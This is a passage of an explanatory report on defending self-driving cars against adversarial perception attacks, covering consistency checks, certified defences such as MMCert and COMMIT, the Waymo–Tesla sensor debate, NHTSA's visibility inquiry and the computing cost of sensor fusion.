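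Any check over time also depends on when the attack starts. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives a language model seven successive frames and asks it to find contradictions. In one case, the car recognises a stop sign in the first three frames, but the attacker changes the label to a speed-limit sign from the fourth frame on. Real signs don't change like this, so the model can identify the attack. But if someone has put stickers on the sign before the car arrives, the car may read it as a speed-limit sign in every frame, leaving no change for the model to find.

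### Two tasks on one image

Many cars already run several networks on each camera image. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object, while an instance segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each one. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use these two outputs to check each other. A box and a segmented object match if they have the same label and overlap by at least a set amount, such as 50%. The score for the whole image is

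*C* = 2*M* / (*N*ᵈ + *N*ˢ)

where *M* is the number of matches, and *N*ᵈ and *N*ˢ are the numbers of objects that the detector and the segmentation network report. (The paper writes this as a harmonic mean, which comes to the same thing.) If the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation network reports 8, and 7 match, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. An attack that makes the detector report 40 objects, of which 4 match, lowers it to 8/48, or 0.17. The system raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold.

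The team at the chip company Qualcomm tested all 30 pairings of six detectors and five segmentation networks on 1,000 images from BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes. The attacker knew everything about one network in the pair and used projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of repeated small steps that made the tank register as an ambulance. The attack ran for 40 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 6.3% of its range.

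The attack cut the average precision of its target, a detector called Faster R-CNN, from 30.2 to 0.18 on a 100-point scale. The same images also reduced a similarly built segmentation network from 19.8 to 1.5, although the attack hadn't targeted it. Both networks reported false objects, but the number, sizes and labels of those objects differed between them. The check therefore worked best on pairs with similar designs, which agree closely on normal images but make different errors under attack. Networks with different designs disagree somewhat even on normal images, which makes an attack harder to detect.

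The best pairs reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 99.9%. The curve plots the share of attacks detected against the share of normal images wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. All 30 pairs scored above 85%, and most above 95%.

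Chen and colleagues then tried two attacks on both networks together. The first tried to maximise the sum of their errors. Both networks failed, but their false outputs still disagreed, with an average score of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for normal images. The second, an adaptive attack, also rewarded outputs that resembled each other, which raised the score to 0.52. Detection was still good, with an AUC of 95% when the attack gave the greatest weight to agreement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed attack is possible.

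A score for the whole image is also poorly suited to finding a small attack in a busy street. These attacks spoiled the whole image, leaving both networks with almost no correct detections, but an attacker might want to hide just one pedestrian. Suppose both networks normally find the same 20 objects, including that pedestrian. If an attack hides the pedestrian from the detector alone, the score falls from 1 to 0.97, which is still above the average for normal images. If it hides the pedestrian from both networks, the score stays at 1.

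The check can still find a mismatch in a quiet street, where a single object makes up much of the score. In a road test, a vehicle approached a printed stop sign designed to fool its detector. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still recognised it, so the check raised an alert. The vehicle recorded the alert but did not act on it.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

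A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Real attacks are surely much rarer. If a car encountered one in every 10,000 hours of driving, there would be 360,000 false alarms for each real attack.

A detector with an excellent AUC can still have a false-alarm rate much higher than 0.1%. Suppose it rates 1% of normal images as more suspicious than a tenth of the attacked ones, and ranks every other pair of normal and attacked images correctly. Its AUC is then 1 − 0.01 × 0.1, or 99.9%. But a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also flag that 1% of normal images, or 360 false alarms an hour.

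Even AD²'s perfect score does not establish how often it would raise false alarms. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,780 normal samples, that limit is 0.17%, or about 61 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. Showing with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours would require running the detector for about 3,000 hours without one.

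The obvious remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) justifies such a rule on the grounds that a tracker keeps an object for some number of frames after the detector loses it, so an attack shorter than that has no effect and needs no alarm.

If errors in successive frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, and the 36 false alarms an hour would fall to one in about 28,000 hours. But whatever causes a false alarm in one frame, such as low sun or an odd-looking lorry, is probably still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, with the overall rate still at 0.1%. The 36 false frames an hour then come in about 18 runs. A quarter of these last three frames or more, so four or five alarms an hour remain.

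An attacker can also exploit the wait. Sahu and colleagues blurred only every eleventh frame of 20-frame-per-second video, and Transfuser's driving score still fell from 100 to 36. A rule that needs two suspicious frames in a row would never respond to this attack. A running total that rises with each suspicious frame and falls slowly afterwards, like the one in LD³, is harder to evade this way, but a slower fall brings back some of the false alarms.

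### What the car should do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how often the alarm is false. At 36 false alarms an hour, slowing down slightly each time would be annoying, but making an emergency stop each time would be dangerous. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt, or switching to a backup controller with prepared actions such as parking safely, but they leave both to future work.

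Interfuser gives some idea of the drawbacks of permanent caution. Sahu and colleagues credit its built-in safety controller for its smaller losses under attack. But even without an attack, the controller made it drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, so it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

The car could also carry on without the suspect sensor, if it can tell which one that is. An alarm from the two-task check points to the camera, since both networks use its image. After the adaptive attack, neither network gave a usable description of the scene, so the car would have to rely on LiDAR, radar or memory of the last good frames while it slowed down.

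As with LD³, an attacker might set off the alarm just to stop the car. The attacker would gain less if the car responded more mildly at first, such as by leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead while collecting more frames.

### MMCert: a proof by voting

No test of a consistency check can cover every attack, because someone may always design a better one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer, however much the attacker knows. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a defence for networks with several inputs.

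The method keeps a small random selection of the pixels, moments of sound or other elements in each input and removes the rest. A network trained on such selections makes a prediction from what remains. The program repeats this with 100 random selections and returns the most common prediction.

The proof depends on how often a small random selection includes an altered element. In one test, the network sorted 3.6-second videos of people speaking into seven emotions. The method kept 5 of each video's 108 picture frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 sound samples. If an attacker alters 8 of each, the selection avoids all the altered frames 68% of the time, all the altered sound samples 90% of the time, and both 61% of the time.

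In those 61% of selections the network sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so its answers can't change. At worst, the attacker takes the other 39% of votes from the leading answer and gives them all to the runner-up. The leader still wins if it was ahead by at least 78 percentage points. In general, and ignoring small rounding terms, the condition is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≥ 2(1 − *q*)

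where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vote shares of the leader and the runner-up, and *q* is the probability that a selection contains nothing altered. Because 100 votes only estimate the true shares, the method uses cautious bounds on them, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

With 8 alterations to each input, MMCert guaranteed the correct emotion for more than 40% of the videos, while an earlier method that drew one random selection from both inputs together guaranteed none. With 10 alterations, MMCert also guaranteed none, because the top emotion then needs a lead of 93 percentage points. Even if all 100 votes agree, they show only that its share is at least about 92% at the required confidence.

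The limits are tight. Eight picture frames last about a quarter of a second, but eight sound samples last less than half a millisecond, so the guarantee does not cover an attack made by playing a noise in the room.

The same holds in a second test, on driving, where the network marked the drivable road using a colour image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. The method kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. By the condition above, it can't certify any pixel's label against more than 31 altered pixels in each image, even if every vote agrees. A six-by-six-pixel patch in each image exceeds that limit. If the attacker alters only the depth image, the limit rises to about 320 pixels, because the method samples fewer depth pixels. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fewer elements from whichever input is easier to attack, provided that accuracy doesn't suffer.

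Within the limit, the attacker may change the chosen elements to any value. But the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that change every pixel slightly, as in the panda and tank examples. Wang and colleagues leave such attacks to later research.

### COMMIT: a proof for a car that turns or moves

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-LiDAR detectors for cases where the car ahead is turned by up to 30° either way or is anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Turning or moving a car changes so many pixels and laser points at once that counting altered elements, as MMCert does, would not help.

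Their method adds random noise to the image and the point cloud many times and uses the median of the network's outputs. A small change to the input can shift this median only so far. If the input changes by a distance *M*ˣ in the image and *M*ᵖ in the point cloud, and the noise has standard deviations σˣ and σᵖ, the new median is at least as high as the old output at percentile

Φ(−√(*M*ˣ²/σˣ² + *M*ᵖ²/σᵖ²))

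where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the root is 0.5 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31. The median confidence after the change is then no lower than the 31st percentile before it.

A turn of 30° is much too large for this bound to cover, so the program divides the range into steps of 0.1° and runs 1,000 noisy copies for each step, 600,000 in all. The bound then only has to cover the small gaps between tested angles. This assumes that the input changes no more within a gap than between its ends. Huang and colleagues checked that assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

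They tested two fusion networks, a camera-only network and a LiDAR-only network in 62 simulated scenes for turning and 62 for distance. All four networks detected every car in the unchanged scenes. The table shows the share of scenes with a guarantee over the whole range. A car counts as "detected" if the network's confidence is above 0.8, and as "located" if the predicted 3D box overlaps the true one by more than half.

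| Network | Sensors | Turned: detected | Turned: located | Moved: detected | Moved: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs is the only network with a guarantee in every column, but fusion isn't always better than one sensor. The camera-only network has a stronger detection guarantee than CLOCs when the car turns, and FocalsConv has none when the car moves. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv depends heavily on image features, so LiDAR doesn't help it much in that case.

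Adding noise made the proof possible and also improved CLOCs' own detection for turns of up to 30°. Without noise, CLOCs detected the car in only 3% of scenes at the worst angle in that range. For turns of up to 10°, however, noise reduced detection from 100% to 89%.

The guarantees hold with 95% confidence, and only for the scenes tested, not for new ones on the road. Each scene had a low-resolution image of 64 by 87 pixels. Vehicles at an angle are common, so the result is more informative about normal variation than about sabotage. The proofs don't cover a vehicle that turns and moves at the same time, a patch on the vehicle, or false laser points or panels beside it.

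## Robotaxis with many sensors and cars with cameras only

Car companies have had to choose their sensors without a proof like MMCert's or COMMIT's, because none covers a taxi in city traffic. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines cameras, LiDAR and radar. Tesla uses only cameras in its robotaxis and in Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance system it sells to car owners. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

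### What each car carries

Waymo says its older robotaxi, a converted Jaguar I-PACE, has 29 cameras. It also has one LiDAR that scans 360 degrees and shorter-range LiDARs at four points on its sides (Waymo, 2020). The newer system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). In February 2026, the company announced that this system would start driving without a human in the Ojai, and named the Hyundai IONIQ 5 as another vehicle that could use it.

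Tesla's usual figure for its own cars is eight exterior cameras, though some newer models have an extra one in the front bumper.

| Sensor | Waymo, Jaguar I-PACE | Waymo, newer system | Tesla, most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| LiDARs | 5 | 4 | none |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | none in use |

(The six radars on the older Waymo are an inference. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports a 42% cut in sensors overall, which fits a fall from 40 to 23.)

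These totals are a poor measure of how many sensors would have to fail together, because most of the cameras point in different directions to cover the full circle and only a few can see a given pedestrian. Waymo could drop 16 cameras partly because the new ones have 17 megapixels each. Waymo (2026) says covering the same view with 5- or 8-megapixel cameras would take more of them.

Waymo's cars also have microphones for sirens and a detailed stored map, which the company treats as one more input. Someone at the roadside can't edit the map, so a covered stop sign would conflict with it. A genuine temporary sign would also conflict with the map, so the car has to tell the two apart.

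Other parts come in pairs, including the computers, the steering motors, the brakes and the units that measure the car's motion. The two motion units check each other, and either takes over if the system detects a fault in the other. This works when the system can tell which unit is faulty. If both seem healthy but give different readings, there is no third unit to show which is right.

### Waymo's argument

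Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, defended the company's use of many sensors in a talk to start-up founders that the press reported in August 2026. He accepted that people drive with only their eyes, and said cameras are a reasonable choice for matching or assisting a human driver. But he said that for a car that has nobody at the wheel and must be far safer than a human driver, "weak sensing" produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He also admitted that more sensors mean more complexity. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) includes this admission and quotes the passage on safety at length.

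Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes his examples of scenes in which the camera image was nearly useless. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the LiDAR still showed a pedestrian at the roadside. LiDAR also showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night. In another case, a car caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't remove, and it used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

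Dolgov also argued that early progress is a poor predictor of a technology's eventual performance. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the one before. A camera-only car might therefore improve quickly for years and still level off short of what a driverless service needs. This argument describes what a plateau would look like, but it isn't a measurement showing that cameras have one, and Dolgov works for a company that has already paid for the other sensors.

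Srikanth Thirumalai made the same case later that month in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). He called several kinds of sensor "indispensable" because each has its own strengths, with cameras used to read signs and the colours of traffic lights.

This division of labour limits the protection. A LiDAR can confirm that a traffic light is there, but it can't detect whether the light is red. A Waymo depends on its cameras for colours and lettering, plus whatever the map can contribute, so an attack on the wording of a sign faces much the same defences as it would in a Tesla. Dolgov said that the sensors are "not backups to each other", although Waymo's pages describe them as providing redundancy. Both descriptions can be true, because camera, LiDAR and radar overlap in detecting whether something solid is in the road, but much less in identifying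 what it is.

Dolgov said that each kind of sensor has its own encoder, whose output goes into a single view of the scene. This design is called mid-level fusion, and a patch seen only by the camera fooled several research networks that use it. Waymo's network is private, and those experiments don't establish whether it has the same weakness. Waymo also has separate collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the main system fails to respond, and another layer of software that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. That software should catch a bad plan, but whether it would catch a plan that seems safe only because the main system has misread the scene depends on where it gets its own information about the road.

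### Tesla's argument, and what happens when sensors disagree

Tesla's argument for using only cameras has changed. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, objected mainly to the cost of LiDARs, calling them "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued that cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is the software problem of extracting it.

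In August 2025, Musk wrote on X that LiDAR and radar make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras the system has to decide which to trust. He said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer, and that this conflict between sensors was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. But by February 2026, Waymo was reporting driverless service on "an expanding network of freeways", in cars that used cameras, LiDAR and radar.

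Disagreement between sensors is a real problem, though. If a camera is wrong about whether there is an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 moments and a radar in 1 of every 100, and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 1.1% of the time. The camera will be right in 91% of those cases. A car that braked whenever either sensor reported an obstacle could easily drive worse than one with no radar.

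But the designer can avoid that by having the car follow the camera whenever the camera and radar disagree. The car then makes the same decisions as a camera-only car, but the disagreement still serves as a warning. In the other 9% of disagreements the camera is wrong, and without the radar the car would have no sign of the error.

When sensors disagree, which one the car should trust also depends on conditions. If fog raises the camera's error rate to 20% and leaves the radar's at 1%, the camera is the one that is wrong in 96% of disagreements. A car that can detect fog can change which sensor it trusts, and a sudden rise in disagreements is a clue that there is fog.

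Musk's argument is stronger against networks that merge features from different sensors, because the disagreement between the sensors is lost in the merging. An extra sensor can then give an attacker another way to fool the network, as the camera did for the road patch that fooled BEVFusion-PKU.

The quality of the extra sensor matters too. Conventional car radars can track moving objects, but Waymo says its higher-resolution imaging radar is better at detecting objects that are stopped or barely moving. Tesla's experience with the radars it abandoned in 2021 may therefore be a poor guide to what a newer radar would add.

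### A wall painted to look like the road

In March 2025 the YouTube presenter Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, released a video that tested a Tesla Model Y against a Lexus carrying a LiDAR made by Luminar. Most of the tests used a child-sized dummy. With Tesla's Autopilot on, the Model Y stopped for the dummy when it was in plain view, when it moved into the road and when it was in front of bright lights, but ran it over in thick fog and in heavy water spray. In the final test Rober blocked the road with a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla drove through the wall at about 40 mph, while the Lexus stopped in this and every other test.

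Viewers objected that the test used Autopilot, an older and simpler product than FSD, and that the winning car used equipment from a company that sells LiDAR. The footage also seemed to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact, and people argued over whether the driver or the car had done it. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. A Model Y with Tesla's older hardware didn't stop on its own, while a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software did.

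Paul's result partly supports Elluswamy. A moving camera receives evidence that the wall is flat, though the software has to be good enough to use it. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second. In the second it takes to go from 60 metres away from the wall to 42, everything painted on the wall grows by 43% in the image, while a real tree 200 metres away would grow by only 10%.

Failures in fog and spray matter more than failures with painted walls, because drivers encounter fog and spray on real roads. The problem is also different, because water in the air removes information from the image that software cannot recover.

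The wall is an attack that wasn't designed to fool LiDAR. The Lexus stopped, which shows that a second kind of sensor can help against such an attack. The test doesn't show whether the car would also stop for an object designed to fool both sensors, like Cao's reshaped cone.

### The regulator's inquiry into poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been examining how FSD performs when its cameras can't see well. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates the case now covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

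The suspected defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which should notice when the cameras can no longer see properly and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or dust in the air, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further similar crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

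A camera-only car has no other type of sensor to disagree with its cameras, so it can only use the images themselves to check whether they are trustworthy. If a radar had detected a vehicle ahead while the cameras showed an empty road, the disagreement would have been evidence that the cameras might be wrong, though nobody has shown that it would have prevented these crashes.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it. In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it claims eliminates the loss of vision in glare.

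In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks what each kind of sensor has contributed to FSD since 2020, how far the system can see in fog, smoke and glare, and what tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before and after it stopped using radar. The agency also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

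The case still appeared to be open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it. An answer matters more now than when the inquiry began, because Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so there is no driver to warn if the cameras fail.

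### What crash figures can show

Electrek reports that Waymo's latest safety report covers 220 million miles without a human driver and shows 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The same article says Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and Waymo supplied its own figure. Even if both figures are right, they reflect each service as a whole and don't isolate the effect of its sensors.

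The services differ in sensors, maps, software, speed limits, choice of streets and staff training. Human supervisors also complicate the comparison, because they prevent some crashes that the software would have caused. To isolate the effect of the sensors, someone would have to run the same software on the same roads with the LiDAR and radar on and then off. Tesla came fairly close to such an experiment when it stopped using radar, so the before-and-after tests that NHTSA has requested could be more informative than any comparison between the companies.

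Tesla has also driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* gives Tesla's total as 380,000 miles, less than a five-hundredth of Waymo's. Even if Tesla had driven those miles without a serious injury, its true rate could still be as high as one serious injury every 127,000 miles, by the same rule applied to AD²'s perfect score. Human drivers do far better than that. Tesla's driverless record is too short to show either that its cars are safe or that cars with only cameras can't be.

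Waymo has driven enough miles to support some conclusions about serious injuries, but too few for a firm comparison of deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 220 million miles of ordinary driving would produce two or three deaths.

For FSD in private cars, even the basic crash rate is hard to work out. The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles means little without the distance those cars drove on FSD in fog or glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off. Nine may also be an undercount, because Tesla has told the agency that limits in its data kept it from identifying every crash in the same way.

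Reports of individual crashes can be just as uncertain. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators hadn't confirmed that it was active. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deaths in crashes where Tesla's systems were recorded as engaged, and notes that much of the federal record is blacked out.

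All these figures come from ordinary driving, so they help show whether extra sensors help with darkness, weather and dirt. They include almost nothing about attackers, and a fleet that had driven a billion miles safely could still fail the first time someone hung Zhu's panels beside a parked car.

### From a false reading to a crash

Attack experiments have the opposite gap, because they measure how often a detector fails but seldom what the vehicle would then do. In an April 2026 review of 48 studies, Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing and a bias towards short tests among the field's main gaps. Cao's cone and Zhu's panels fit that judgement, since both caused collisions only in software.

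The difference matters because a car doesn't act on single frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to work out what it takes for a sensor error to affect how the vehicle moves. For each attack, two experts separately drew a graph of the errors it causes and the conditions under which each leads to the next, then reconciled their versions. The review's ratings are coarse, such as low, medium or high for how consistently an attack works from frame to frame.

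Tracking, the first stage after detection, can help or hinder the attacker. If a tracker drops an object after five missed frames in a row, an attack that hides the object in a random half of frames has only a 3% chance of hiding it for all of a given five, while one that works in 90% of frames has a 59% chance. When the attack invents an object, tracking helps the attacker, because once the tracker has accepted the object, it fills in the frames where the deception failed.

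Prediction can enlarge a small error. Suppose a phantom car in the next lane drifts sideways by 10 centimetres per frame, at 10 frames a second. After half a second it has moved only 50 centimetres, but the software has measured a sideways speed of one metre per second and predicts that in three more seconds the phantom will have moved another 3 metres, into the real car's path.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues use a similar case to show why the route of attack matters. To make a car brake hard directly, an attacker has to use false laser points to create an object very close to it, which is difficult within 5 metres against modern LiDARs. It is easier to create a moving phantom at medium range and let the prediction software forecast an imminent collision. The phantom has to persist over many frames, which the review considers achievable with existing equipment.

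To affect the car's driving, a false reading also has to outweigh the other sensors during fusion, and the resulting error has to matter to the car's plan. A phantom object in a lane that the car has no reason to enter may change nothing. The system has time to correct an error far ahead, but a correction may come too late if the error is close by. In Zhu's drone test, the sensors sometimes detected the hidden car at close range, but the planned drive still ended in a collision.

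The review assumes a car with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, and leaves out end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. Tesla describes recent versions of FSD as end-to-end, and Waymo has been replacing many specialised modules with a few large models. Outsiders have hardly begun to test how errors grow or die out inside either company's software.

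## What extra inputs cost in computing, delay, power and money

An extra sensor can help only after the car has read it, processed its data and combined the result with its other data. Meanwhile, the car keeps moving, and at 30 metres a second, a motorway speed, it covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds.

Part of the delay comes before any computing. A camera that takes 12 pictures a second leaves 83 milliseconds between them. If a pedestrian steps out just after one picture, the car travels another 2.5 metres before the camera records them. Computing then adds to the delay. *FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) gives 72 metres as the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 120 km/h. At that speed, a recognition system that takes 333 milliseconds adds 11 metres, and one that takes 20 milliseconds adds 67 centimetres.

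### The raw data

The cars that recorded the nuScenes dataset had six cameras, each taking 12 pictures a second at 1,600 by 900 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, each picture is 4.3 megabytes, so the six cameras together produce 311 megabytes a second, or 1.1 terabytes an hour. Thirteen 17-megapixel cameras, like those on Waymo's newer cars, would produce 6.6 gigabytes a second at ten pictures a second each.

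LiDAR produces much less data. A LiDAR that completes 20 scans a second, with 30,000 points per scan and each point stored as four four-byte numbers, would produce 9.6 megabytes a second, about a thirtieth of what the six cameras produce.

Few networks process all those pixels. The fusion network BEVFusion first shrinks each picture to 704 by 256 pixels, an eighth of the original number. Using more pixels brings diminishing returns. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that using nine times as many pixels, 1,056 by 384 instead of 352 by 128, raised the detection score from 64.0 to 67.2 out of 100.

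### Camera and LiDAR in one network

The MIT version of BEVFusion, which a patch on the road could fool through its cameras, shows where the time goes. One image network turns each of the six shrunken pictures into a grid of 88 by 32 features. The program then has to place those features on a map of the scene viewed from above, but a picture doesn't contain distances. So for each feature, the network estimates how likely each of 118 distances is, from 1 to 60 metres, and puts a copy of the feature at every distance, weighted by its likelihood. This produces 6 × 88 × 32 × 118, or about two million, points per frame. The program then adds up the points that fall in each cell of the map.

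Meanwhile, a LiDAR network divides the point cloud into cells 7.5 centimetres wide, extracts features and flattens them into a matching map. The program stacks the two maps, and the final layers find objects in the combined map.

Adding up the two million points originally took more than 500 milliseconds, while the rest of the network took about 100. Each point always falls in the same cell as long as the cameras don't move relative to the car, so Liu and colleagues had the program work out the cells once and store them. They also rewrote the addition so that the graphics processor handles all the cells in parallel. These changes cut the step to 12 milliseconds without changing the result. The delay an extra sensor adds therefore depends a good deal on how efficient the software is.

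The table compares BEVFusion with networks that use one kind of sensor, all running on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics processor from 2020. Operations are given in billions of multiply-and-add steps per frame, and the score is mean average precision on nuScenes, out of 100. The delay for the camera-only network comes from Sanitz and colleagues' comparison.

| Network | Sensors | Operations | Delay | Frames per second | Score |
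|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | Cameras | – | 64 ms | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 65.5 | 34.4 ms | 29.1 | 52.3 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 153.5 | 80.7 ms | 12.4 | 59.6 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 253.2 | 119.2 ms | 8.4 | 68.5 |

BEVFusion takes 48% longer than CenterPoint and scores 8.9 points higher. Running BEVDet and CenterPoint one after the other would take 145 milliseconds. BEVFusion is faster than that, partly because both sensors share its final layers. But at 8.4 frames a second, it is too slow to process every frame from cameras that record 12 a second.

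These scores do not penalize delay. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses one that does. On the same kind of processor, BEVFusion's score falls from 68.4 to 49.2, while that of a weaker version of PointPillars falls only from 39.0 to 38.0. BEVFusion still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 29 points to 11. BEVFormer, a slow camera-only network with a delay of 416 milliseconds, falls from 41.7 to 18.3.

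In the same study, BEVFormer needed 5,435 mebibytes of memory, PointPillars 7,512 and BEVFusion 8,246, so fusion used only 10% more than the LiDAR network. The increase can be much larger. *PALIN* (2026) adds near-infrared images to a LiDAR detector, which raises memory use from 3.7 to 5.7 gigabytes and the delay from 36 to 53 milliseconds.

### A faster successor

FastBEVFusion takes 17.1 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a newer and faster processor. It spreads each image feature evenly along its line of sight instead of estimating distance. A fusion layer then learns which image features belong with each LiDAR feature. The image network takes 6.5 milliseconds, the LiDAR network 4.7, fusion 2.8 and the final detection layers 3.1.

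Computing would take 7.8 milliseconds without the camera and the fusion step, or 9.6 without the LiDAR and the fusion step. Using both sensors therefore roughly doubles the computing time, but the total is well under the 83 milliseconds between pictures. A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels 28 centimetres in the time taken by camera processing and fusion.

Some of the speed comes from design choices that reduce accuracy. FastBEVFusion uses a smaller image network and LiDAR cells 20 centimetres wide, and it scores 62.1, compared with BEVFusion's 68.5. With a larger image network it scores 63.4, but the delay rises to 41 milliseconds.

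*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes a network that also predicts where other road users will go. It takes 139.8 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, compared with 117.3 for a similar camera-only network without LiDAR. Using smaller images and no stored map cuts the camera-only network's delay to 52.5 milliseconds, mostly because of the smaller images. A designer short of computing time could therefore save more by shrinking the images than by removing the LiDAR, although small images make distant signs and pedestrians harder to recognise.

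### Which costs grow with the number of inputs

When each sensor's data is processed separately, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of sensors. Going from six cameras to twelve of the same kind doubles the number of images the network has to process. The network can use the same weights for every image, so the memory for weights doesn't grow, but the memory for intermediate results does. A new kind of sensor usually needs its own network and extra layers to combine the results. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, gives these as the reasons why fusion detectors often need more computation than other kinds.

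Once the features are on a shared map, later steps take the same amount of computing regardless of the number of cameras, because the map has a fixed number of cells. Planning and steering also don't need to run separately for each sensor.

If a system compares every input with every other, doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With *n* inputs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three inputs, 15 for six and 253 for the 23 cameras, LiDARs and radars on a newer Waymo. Most of these comparisons would be pointless, because a camera facing forwards and one facing backwards see different scenes. Six cameras in a ring, each with a view that overlaps only those of its two neighbours, need six comparisons instead of 15. A system can also compare each sensor with one combined estimate, which takes *n* comparisons. But if a sensor with false readings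 has already shifted the estimate, a correct sensor can look wrong, as in the Kalman filter attack.

FastBEVFusion reduces each sensor's map to 4,096 cells and relates every LiDAR cell to every image cell, which makes nearly 17 million pairs. *PALIN* tested an alternative that scans through the cells in sequence, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of cells. This reduced the operations for fusion from about 1.4 billion to 12 million, but the delay of the whole system fell only from 54.8 to 50.0 milliseconds. Operation counts are a poor predictor of delay because a graphics processor performs many operations in parallel and spends much of its time on other steps.

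Fusion's share of the delay varies between designs. It is 16% in FastBEVFusion. In *MambaFusion* (2026), which uses eight-frame sequences on an Nvidia A100, it is 26.5%, about the same as the share from the LiDAR network (28.6%) or the camera network (24.4%).

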